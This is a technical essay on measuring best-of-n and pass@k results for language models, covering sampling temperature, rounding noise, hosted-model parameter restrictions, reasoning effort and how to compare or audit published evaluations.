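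Suppose rounding shifts the gap between the top two tokens' scores by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The table shows how often the model picks the second token.

| Gap between the scores | Temperature 0, with rounding | Temperature 1, no rounding | Temperature 1, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.9% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
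| 4 | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

At temperature 0, outputs vary only because of rounding, which can change the chosen token only when another is nearly tied with the most likely one. At temperature 1, sampling already picks the second most likely token often, and rounding leaves that rate unchanged to one decimal place.

Best-of-n at temperature 0 can therefore show a selection gain that should not exist. In the Feynman test, no answer appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random would differ at least 92 percent of the time. Differently worded answers can be equally right or wrong, but suppose the branch that appeared eight times in 1,000 had led to the only correct answers on some task. A perfect checker choosing among 100 candidates would then have had a 55 percent chance of finding a correct one, compared with no chance on a batch-invariant server.

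That 55 percent would depend as much on the server's traffic as on the model, and it would be hard to reproduce. Requests sent together may share a batch and get the same rounding errors, so 100 requests sent at once could produce fewer distinct answers than 100 spread over a day. The pass@k formula assumes independent draws from one distribution, and candidates that differ only because of rounding errors don't reliably meet either condition.

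The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. On AIME, the standard deviation is 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or about half a question. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it is 9.2 points, about as much as one would expect on 30 questions if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct. When a model reasons at length in BF16, a single greedy answer may be closer to a random draw than to a fixed result.

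### Noise or shift?

More draws reduce random noise of this kind, but they don't remove a shift, which is a change in the distribution that affects every draw. In principle, an experimenter can easily tell the two apart by averaging four times as many draws on each setup. Noise between the averages should fall by half, while a shift should stay the same size.

Yuan and colleagues report the figures needed for this test. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.95 on six setups that differed in batch size and number of GPUs. The table shows how much the average single-answer score on AIME 2024 in BF16 varied across the six setups, as a standard deviation in points.

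| Model | 16 draws per question | 64 draws per question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The average over the four models falls by slightly more than half, from 1.13 to 0.46 points, as expected from noise, and there is no sign of an underlying shift. The size of these values is also consistent with noise. At the variance per draw in Miller's example, ordinary sampling on 30 questions would give a standard deviation of 1.9 points with 16 draws and 0.9 with 64.

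Yuan and colleagues interpret these results as a source of variance beyond the intended randomness, which calls for more runs. I think it more likely that rounding only removes the repeatability that a fixed seed would have given. In FP32, Qwen2.5's standard deviation was exactly 0 at both 16 and 64 draws, which suggests that the setups shared their seeds and returned the same answers. Rounding in BF16 would then act like a change of seed, and would not widen error bars that already included the noise from the draws. However, six setups are too few to rule out a shift of half a point.

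Changes of precision, provider or model version are more likely to shift the average score. The figures above describe the spread within one number format, so we can't tell from them whether the average differs between formats. A provider that compresses a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits changes them in the same way for every request, so the resulting error does not average out. The error may still be small. With independent sampling, the 8-bit Llama in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' experiment tied with the original.

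A service can also shift the distribution by changing a default. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the default top-p for all its models had changed from 0.999 to 0.99. If a wrong token has probability 0.992 and the right one 0.005, the old default keeps both, but the new one keeps only the wrong token. The same request to the same model would therefore have sampled from different distributions before and after the change.

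### Hosted models that refuse a temperature

Anthropic has tightened its rules on sampling settings in steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it told users to set either temperature or top-p in a request, but not both. That already ruled out a temperature sweep with top-p fixed at a non-default value.

Any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, and on Opus 4.8, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Anthropic gives the same rule for Sonnet 5, and its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error. For Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* state that each of the three parameters can return an error, and Anthropic tells developers to remove them.

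Some older models are less restrictive about sampling settings, but providers eventually retire them. Sonnet 4.6 still appeared to accept non-default values in November 2026. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, after which nobody can rerun a temperature sweep on it through Anthropic's own service. With an open model, anyone who keeps the weights can repeat the experiment.

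The sampling settings a service accepts can depend on the model's reasoning mode. In May 2025, Anthropic allowed only top-p values between 0.95 and 1 when extended thinking was on. OpenAI and Google set their own rules, so an experimenter has to check the company's current documentation for the exact model and reasoning mode.

Best-of-n still works on a model with fixed settings, since repeated requests at the defaults can give different answers. But experimenters can't adjust the temperature to suit n or lower it for an unreliable reward model. They also can't run a greedy baseline, though selection gain can be measured without one.

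Anthropic recommends guiding a model's behaviour with prompts instead of sampling parameters. An experimenter could add variety by wording the request differently for each candidate, but this is no longer best-of-n in the usual sense, and the pass@k formula may not fit. Suppose a model solves a task half the time with one wording and never with another. If the experimenter takes one draw from each, at least one is correct 50 percent of the time. Pooling many draws, half from each wording, and applying the formula for k = 2 gives an estimate of about 44 percent, because the formula also counts pairs in which both draws come from the same wording.

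### Settings that a service ignores

An experimenter who gets an error at least knows that something is wrong. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that temperature, top-p and top-k "will be ignored" for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same for Sonnet 5. A sweep over six temperatures would then run without an error and compare six samples from the same distribution.

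With a standard error of 2 points per score, the highest of the six scores would by chance exceed their mean by 2.5 points on average, and the experimenter might report an optimal temperature that doesn't exist. With larger samples, the scores would agree closely, and the experimenter might conclude that the model is insensitive to temperature.

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, had the same problem. According to OpenRouter, the service ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. Before then, a sweep over that setting on those models would have compared runs with no difference in effort. The same script run afterwards would have varied the effort, with no change in the code.

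### Reasoning effort as a hidden setting

On models that don't accept a temperature setting, effort may be the main setting experimenters can still control, and its default can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify effort runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Opus 5.5. Changing only the model name in such a request therefore changes the effort too.

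Setting both models to the same effort level does not fully solve this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels. It advises developers to repeat their effort tests and leave room for the extra thinking in the limit on answer length. If the limit stays the same, the newer model may run out of space on hard tasks, and a checker will count the unfinished answers as wrong.

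Effort matters for best-of-n because it changes both the success rate and the cost of a candidate. Suppose high effort solves a task 30 percent of the time and medium effort 20 percent, but medium uses half as many tokens. With a perfect checker, the success rates in percent are:

| | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 94.2 | 99.7 |
| Medium effort | 83.2 | 97.2 |

High effort scores higher than medium effort at equal n. But 16 candidates at medium effort cost the same as eight at high effort, and they score 97.2 percent against 94.2 percent for high effort. If a paper reports n without the effort level and the tokens used, readers can't tell which comparison it made.

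### A watermark that can switch off during a sweep

Anthropic has begun adding a hidden statistical pattern to Claude's text so that software can estimate whether Claude wrote it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that a secret key and the most recent tokens determine pseudorandom scores for the candidate tokens, and sampling then favours tokens with good scores.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the method has no practical impact on the quality or content of the outputs. Best-of-n results also depend on whether repeated draws are independent. A watermark could leave the quality of each answer unchanged and still make answers to the same prompt more alike, because it favors the same next tokens whenever the recent tokens are the same. Whether Claude's watermark does this would need to be measured.

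Anthropic cautions that text from Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark when temperature, top-p or top-k is not at its default. A temperature sweep on that model could therefore compare watermarked text at the default with unwatermarked text at other temperatures.

### Checks to run on a service

1. Send one request with a non-default temperature directly to the company that runs the model. An error settles the question. If the request succeeds, the service may have applied the setting or ignored it, and the next check can distinguish the two.

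2. Compare outputs at two requested temperatures. Choose a prompt with a one-word answer that varies at the default setting, and draw it 100 times at each temperature. If the most common answer has a 67 percent share at temperature 1, as in the three-token example, it should have about 87 percent at 0.5 and nearly 100 percent at 0. Similar shares at all temperatures suggest that the service ignores the setting. Counting distinct long answers is less reliable, since rounding alone can produce dozens of them at temperature 0.

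3. Repeat the second check for reasoning effort, using the number of tokens generated instead of the answers. If low and high effort use about the same number of tokens on hard tasks, the setting probably isn't getting through.

4. Where the service accepts temperature 0, send some of the tasks 20 times at that setting, spread over different hours. Count how often the verdict changes from right to wrong, as well as how often the text changes. This shows how much accidental variety the service adds.

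5. Mix the conditions in time. If all the requests at temperature 0.5 run on Monday and all those at 1.0 on Tuesday, a change to the service overnight will look like an effect of temperature. Sending them in random order spreads any such change over both.

6. Rerun a fixed set of reference tasks at the start and end of the experiment. With 50 tasks and 20 draws on each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the variance per draw is the same as in Miller's example. That is enough to detect a shift of about 5 points most of the time. A smaller shift can still matter for rare successes, so the reference set should include some tasks that the model seldom solves.

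7. Turn off automatic fallback to other models. On Opus 5.5, a declined request comes back as a normal response marked as a refusal, and Anthropic offers an option that retries it on another model. With that option on, the n candidates may come from two models.

8. Log the provider, the full model identifier, the date and time, every setting sent, the effort level, the reason each answer stopped and the number of tokens it used. If an intermediary can choose between several hosts for an open model, fix the host and record its number format too.

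## Comparing models and papers that used different settings

The ranking of two models can change with temperature, even if both run at the same temperature in each comparison. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and a perfect checker selects from ten candidates for each task. The table gives each model's chance of success per draw and the resulting scores on the whole test.

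| | A at 0.2 | B at 0.2 | A at 1 | B at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, per draw | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hard tasks, per draw | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Score with one draw | 45.5% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| Score with ten draws | 55% | 67% | 78% | 70% |

With ten draws, both models solve almost every easy task, so the ranking depends on the hard tasks. At temperature 0.2, A solves 10 percent of the hard tasks and B solves 34 percent. At temperature 1, A solves 57 percent and B solves 40 percent.

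A at temperature 1 beats B at either temperature, and its selection gain there is 34 points. But if one paper reported A at temperature 0.2 and another reported B at temperature 1, a reader would see 55 percent for A and 70 percent for B and conclude that B is better by 15 points. The reader would also see a selection gain of 9 points for A and 47 for B, and might decide that A benefits little from repeated tries.

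### Why the same temperature is not the same treatment

Temperature divides a model's token scores, so its effect depends on how far apart those scores are. If the top token leads its only rival by 2 points in one model and by 4 points in another, then at temperature 1 the first model samples it 88 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. The second model has to run at temperature 2 to match the first at temperature 1. If further training doubled all of a model's scores, the trained model at temperature 1 would have the same token probabilities as the original at 0.5.

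*Entropy Regularization* (2026) applies this argument to a training method that sharpens a model's distribution. A comparison at one fixed temperature cannot by itself show whether the training made wrong answers less likely or only lowered the effective temperature. Greedy decoding avoids the problem, because rescaling the logits doesn't change which token ranks highest, but it can't be used to measure best-of-n performance.

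Real training changes some scores more than others, so no single conversion factor works everywhere. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. On the AMC 2023 problems, the trained version's entropy was 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy to 0.47, about the level of the original model at 0.6.

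### Four ways to set up the comparison

An experimenter can choose among four designs, each suited to a different question.

| Design | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | Which model does better at this setting? | The setting may suit one model more than the other |
| Settings tuned for each model on held-out tasks | Which model does better when each runs well? | Unequal tuning can create a winner |
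| Settings matched on measured diversity | Does one model still lead when the candidates are equally varied? | The answer depends on the measure of diversity |
| Full sweep | At which settings does each model lead? | Cost |

Identical settings are the right choice when something outside the experiment fixes them, such as a product that always runs at temperature 1. They also take the least compute. In the opening example, though, the shared temperature determines which model wins, so the experimenter has to choose it before seeing any results.

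If the temperature is tuned separately for each model, with 0.2 and 1 as the only options, A wins by 78 to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues tuned this way when they compared Codex with Codex-S, and so did Hochlehnert and colleagues when they retested published mathematics models. The tuning has to use the planned n. With one draw, 0.2 would be the better temperature for both models, and A would lead by only 3.5 points. Both models also need the same tuning effort, as the dispute over min-p showed.

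Matching two models on diversity can help explain a difference between them, but it requires a measure of diversity. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses two, based on 32 answers to each question. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Answer entropy depends only on how often each final answer appears. If 32 differently worded solutions all end in the same number, token entropy may be high, but answer entropy is 0. If half end in one number and half in another, answer entropy is 0.69. For an arithmetic problem with a single correct answer, only differences in the final answer can help a checker.

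Answer entropy is also an imperfect measure to match, because it falls when a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 95 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each has only one wrong answer. Their answer entropies are 0.20 and 0.67 nats, so the first model would have to become much less accurate to match the second's entropy. Two models with the same average entropy can also differ on individual tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a sharper distribution helps on easy prompts, while variety is needed on prompts at the edge of a model's ability.

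A full sweep with a fine enough grid contains the data for the other three designs. With 200 tasks and 50 answers to each, testing one setting requires 10,000 answers per model, while testing all 18 combinations of six temperatures and three cutoffs requires 180,000. The highest of the 18 scores is partly due to luck, so the winning settings need a rerun on new tasks.

Many papers vary the temperature for only one of the models they compare. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a hybrid of the original and trained models. The hybrid samples from the original model unless the two disagree on the next token, in which case it takes the trained model's most probable token. On 120 AIME problems with 256 samples each, the trained model scored 58.3 percent at temperature 0.4, 61.4 at 0.6 and 59.1 at 0.8. The hybrid, tested only at 0.6, scored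 67.5 percent.

Here the sweep favoured the trained model, which was tested at three temperatures while the hybrid was tested at one, so unequal tuning can't explain the hybrid's lead. Noise is a bigger concern, because the lead is 6.1 points and, if the scores come from exactly 256 draws per problem, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference. The scores are also too noisy to show which of the three temperatures is best.

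### A small model against GPT-4-Turbo

A difference in the number of draws can matter even more than a difference in temperature. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, could outperform the much larger GPT-4-Turbo when a perfect checker selected the best of Llama's answers. The tests were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (HumanEval) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux).

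Llama had many tries and a checker with access to the right answers, while the GPT-4-Turbo scores in the paper are for single answers. On the multiple-choice test, this difference alone could produce the result. GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6 percent with greedy decoding, and blind guessing among four options would score 86.7 percent with seven tries and a perfect checker.

The mathematics result is more useful in practice, because Llama also beat GPT-4-Turbo there when a reward model without access to the answers selected from only eight candidates. This is fair evidence that a small model with a good selector can replace a single answer from a larger model. Doing so saves money only if eight short answers plus the reward model cost less than the larger model's one answer. To show that Llama is the better model at equal n, Song and colleagues would have needed to give GPT-4-Turbo eight tries as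 well.

All the models sampled at temperature 1 with no nucleus cutoff, and this affected them very differently. The HumanEval scores below are the percentages of problems solved with a single answer.

| Model | Greedy | Average at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 48.2 | 35.7 |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by 5.5 points and Llama's by 26.7. Llama led Yi-1.5-6B by 10 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 4 when both were sampled. The 10-point lead is larger than chance would usually produce on 164 problems, while the 4-point deficit is borderline. Llama's gain from best-of-n selection would look 26.7 points smaller if measured from its greedy score instead of its sampled average.

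### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The most disputed comparison in this area concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on whether an automatic checker accepts its answers. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one draw, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of draws. On the mathematics set Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 draws. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones.

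The base and trained models both ran at temperature 0.6 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.95, a limit of 16,384 tokens and the same prompt. That prompt put the base models at a disadvantage because it left out the worked examples that researchers often give them. Without these examples, the base models frequently wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Part of the trained models' lead with one sample may therefore come from having learned the format.

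One study swept the sampling temperature and found that the base model got worse above 1, while the trained model was fairly stable. The researchers chose 0.6 because both models did well there. They then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still underperformed the base model, so they concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the difference in pass@k.

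The entropy check makes it less likely that temperature is the whole explanation. But it covered only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and the temperature that matches average entropy may not be the one that gives the best pass@k with hundreds of draws. The number of answers drawn also equaled the largest k on each curve, so the estimates are noisiest at the large values of k where the base models score higher.

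Their own results also vary with the length of training. On 821 competition problems held out from training, the base model scored 69.1 percent at 256 draws, and models trained with six different algorithms scored from 67.0 to 69.7 percent. On another test, MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. Training one of them for longer lowered its score on the competition problems to 63.9 percent. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a difference on the competition problems is about 1.6 points, so the drop after longer training is probably real, but most of the smaller gaps could be noise.

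Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossings are statistically sound. Yang compared the two models on the same prompts and required clear evidence that the trained model led early and the base model led later. In the raw curves, four of the trained models used by Yue and colleagues fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 draws. Three of these crossings failed the test, and the fourth passed narrowly but failed after a correction for the number of models.

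But failing to detect a small effect is weak evidence against it. The base models' leads at 128 draws were typically about 2 points, and Yang calculates that a test with 1,000 prompts would often miss a real loss of about 1 point. The prompts and token limit also differed from those in the original experiments.

The token limit turned out to be a confound of its own, because the checker counts an unfinished answer as wrong and base models tend to run out of space more often. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 prompts at three limits:

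| Token limit | Unfinished answers, base | Unfinished answers, trained | Trained model's lead, one draw | Trained model's lead, most draws | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (64 draws) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (256 draws) | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (64 draws) | Supported |

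More than half of the trained model's single-answer lead at the shortest token limit disappeared when the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers. But the token limit probably doesn't explain the results of Yue and colleagues. In Yang's tests of three of their larger Qwen pairs, the base models left fewer than 2 percent of answers unfinished at 8,000 tokens, and a short limit usually puts the base model at a disadvantage.

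On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models clearly fell behind their base model, by about 2 points at 128 draws, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small base model with four variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 draws and stayed behind up to 4,096.

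The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. One trained model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On problems like the unsolved one, the trained models usually repeated the same wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a try as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, since a base model may reach some right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had a correct solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the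 counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain all of the base model's successes, but the AIME sample is tiny.

Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a trained version of it, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They ran Polaris-4B at temperature 1.4. Qwen3-4B never quite caught up at a single temperature, however many draws it had. When they spread its draws over many temperatures, both models solved 27 problems, though not the same 27. Only Qwen3-4B was given several temperatures, so the tie shows what it could reach with that advantage, not how the two models compare under equal treatment.

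These results support a small loss at large k for some trained models at temperature 0.6. Yang also used temperature 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.95 throughout, so despite the better statistics, it is unclear whether the losses would remain if each model ran at its best temperature for that k.

### Whether a higher temperature restores lost variety

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how models lose variety in their answers when trained on worked solutions. As they trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on grade-school mathematics, its single-answer score kept rising, but its pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. Raising the temperature, to as much as 1.6, improved pass@k, but never to the level of a model made by averaging the weights of an early and a late version from the same training run. The averaged model also matched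 or beat the late version on single answers.

They explain the difference with a bound. If ρ is a task's success rate per draw, then for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

Pass@k can improve if the average failure rate falls or if the failure rate varies less between tasks. In the opening example, raising Model A's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increases its average failure rate from 0.545 to 0.56 but lowers the variance from 0.198 to 0.130. The drop in variance has the larger effect, so pass@2 rises from 50 to 56 percent. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, averaging the weights lowered both the average failure rate and the variance.

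The bound is exact for two draws but very loose for many. For A at temperature 0.2 and ten draws, it gives 97 percent, while the true score is 55 percent. It is useful for understanding the trade-off but not for predicting a score.

Tuning the cutoffs did not close the gap either. Dang and colleagues searched five temperatures with several values each of top-k, nucleus and min-p. The best pass@8 was between 75.6 and 76.0 percent for every method, including sampling without a tuned cutoff. Submitting the eight most common distinct final answers would have scored 90.1 percent, because many of the ordinary samples repeated answers already drawn.

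These were mostly models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, tested on simple mathematics. Their default settings also applied a nucleus cutoff of 0.9 and limited sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. If those limits stayed on during the temperature tests, unrestricted sampling might have behaved differently. Still, the results agree with the entropy check by Yue and colleagues. A higher temperature makes a trained model's answers more varied, but it does not make the model behave as it did before that training.

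### Many models, each with its own setting

When each model runs at a different setting, no analysis of the scores can separate the effect of the model from that of the setting. In the opening example, A at 0.2 scores 15 points below B at 1. There are two ways to split that gap:

- Changing A's temperature from 0.2 to 1 adds 23.5 points, and A then leads B by 8.5.
- Changing B's temperature from 1 to 0.2 takes away 3 points, and A then trails B by 12.

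Both calculations are correct, but they rank the two models in opposite orders because temperature affects each model differently. Neither calculation is possible from the two published scores alone.

Adding more models does not remove a confound between model type and temperature. Suppose a study of twenty models finds that those trained to reason at length gain more from best-of-n, but it ran those models at temperature 1 and the others at 0.2. The larger gain could come entirely from temperature, and testing forty models divided in the same way would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the study had assigned temperatures to models at random, temperature would add noise instead of a consistent bias, though with twenty models the noise could still be large.

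Tuning each model separately also gives each its own setting, but the experimenter chooses all the settings by one stated rule. This allows a valid comparison of models tuned by that rule, though it doesn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of their temperatures.

### Crossing models, prompts and settings

In a crossed design, every model runs at every setting on every prompt. With four models, three temperatures, 300 prompts and 20 draws per combination, this takes 72,000 answers, though there are several ways to reduce that number.

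The first way to reduce sampling is to take fewer draws per prompt rather than use fewer prompts, as long as each prompt's pool is at least as large as the planned n. In Yang's simulations of one pair of models, 4,000 prompts with 128 draws per model gave an 88 percent chance of detecting the base model's advantage, while 1,000 prompts with 512 draws per model gave a 49 percent chance. Both designs used about a million answers.

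An experimenter can also divide the prompts at random into three groups of 100 and use a different temperature for each group, with all four models answering every prompt. This takes 24,000 answers. Because the models answer the same prompts at the same temperature, each comparison between them stays paired. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 35 points across prompts, its standard error is 3.5 points at each temperature, compared with 2.0 in the full design. The change in that difference from one temperature to another has a standard error of about 5 points. In the opening example that change is 20.5 points, so even this smaller design would probably detect it.

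Giving each model a different temperature on the same prompt to save money would be a mistake, because every comparison on that prompt would again mix the effects of model and temperature. If the prompt's wording may also matter, two or three wordings can rotate across the tasks, with all models getting the same wording for a given task.

When the main question is which model does best, it is more efficient to work in two stages:

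1. Run all four models at four temperatures on 60 tuning prompts, with 20 draws each. This takes 19,200 answers.
2. Run each model on 240 new prompts at two settings, its own best temperature and one temperature that all the models share. This takes at most 38,400 answers, and fewer if a model's best temperature is the shared one.

The total is 57,600 answers, compared with 96,000 for all four temperatures on all 300 prompts. The second stage provides both the comparison at identical settings and the comparison at separately tuned settings. Sixty prompts may be too few to find the best temperature, but they should be enough to avoid a very bad one.

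Researchers can also reuse the same answers to test several values of n and several selectors. If a hosted model has no adjustable temperature, it can be tested only at its default, so any comparison with it is between systems as their providers serve them.

### Auditing a published result

A best-of-n result needs the following details before others can check it or compare it with their own:

1. The exact model version, the full prompt, the reasoning effort, and the token limit with the share of unfinished answers.
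2. The temperature, every cutoff, the order in which the software applies them, and the software version or hosting company.
3. The number of candidates n, the size of the pool, the formula for the score, and how the seeds differ between candidates.
4. The selector, including whether it had access to the correct answers or hidden tests.
5. The single-answer score at the same settings, the best-of-n score, and the error bars for both.
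6. How the experimenters chose the settings, how many they tried for each model, and on which tasks.
7. The number of correct answers and draws for every task.

The last item is the most valuable because, with a perfect checker, a reader can use it to recalculate pass@k for any k up to the pool size and to compare two models task by task.

Some missing details can be partly recovered:

| Missing detail | What a reader can infer |
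|---|---|
| Temperature | If every task succeeds always or never, the candidates were probably near-identical, because of a low temperature or reused seeds. Otherwise, very little |
| Cutoffs | The likely defaults, if the paper names the software version and the model's settings file |
| Pool size | Nothing certain. It is safest to assume that the pool held only k draws, which gives the widest error bars |
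| Single-answer score | It lies between pass@k divided by k and pass@k |
| Token limit | Nothing reliable |
| Search for the best settings | Nothing reliable. The best score may owe something to luck |

When a perfect checker selects from independent draws, a simple calculation can show whether the reported scores fit together. Apart from noise, pass@k can never exceed 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, and it reaches this limit only if all the tasks are equally hard. A pass@1 of 20 percent therefore allows a pass@10 of at most 89 percent. If a paper reports 95 percent, the two scores probably come from different settings, such as greedy decoding for one and sampling for the other.

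The second calculation fills in a missing n. If a paper gives the failure rates for one and ten draws, the failure rate for five is at most

(failure rate for 1)^(5/9) × (failure rate for 10)^(4/9)

For A at temperature 1, this puts pass@5 at 63 percent or more, and pass@5 can't exceed pass@10, which is 78 percent. The true pass@5 is 67 percent. If another paper reports 80 percent with five draws on the same test, its model did better at n = 5, at least under the settings the two papers used.

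The scoring formula also needs checking. Dang and colleagues used the biased shortcut, with success rates estimated from 100 draws. For a task with a true success rate of 1 percent, the shortcut gives an average pass@32 of 24 percent, compared with the true value of 27.5 percent. This matters little within their paper, where all models are scored the same way, but it could distort a comparison with other papers.

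Scores from two papers are directly comparable if they share the tasks, checker, n, prompt and token limit, and if both papers used the same decoding settings or tuned them by the same rule. The difference also has to be larger than the noise. A mismatch doesn't undermine the comparison if it can only have lowered the higher score. For example, with a perfect checker, a model that scores 72 percent with five samples would score at least as much with ten, so it beats a model that scores 68 percent with ten under the published settings. This reasoning fails when a reward model chooses the answer, because extra samples can then lower the score.

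If the papers used different temperatures or selectors, a claim about the models themselves requires a new run. The smallest useful run tests each model at the other paper's settings. In the opening example, running A at temperature 1 gives 78 percent, which reverses the published ranking. Running B at 0.2 gives 67 percent, so temperature hardly affects B's score. Before trusting the new scores, the experimenter should repeat both published combinations on some of the tasks, since a different prompt or token limit could also change the scores. If a provider has retired one of the models or no longer accepts the setting, the claim must be limited to the two systems as the papers ran them.
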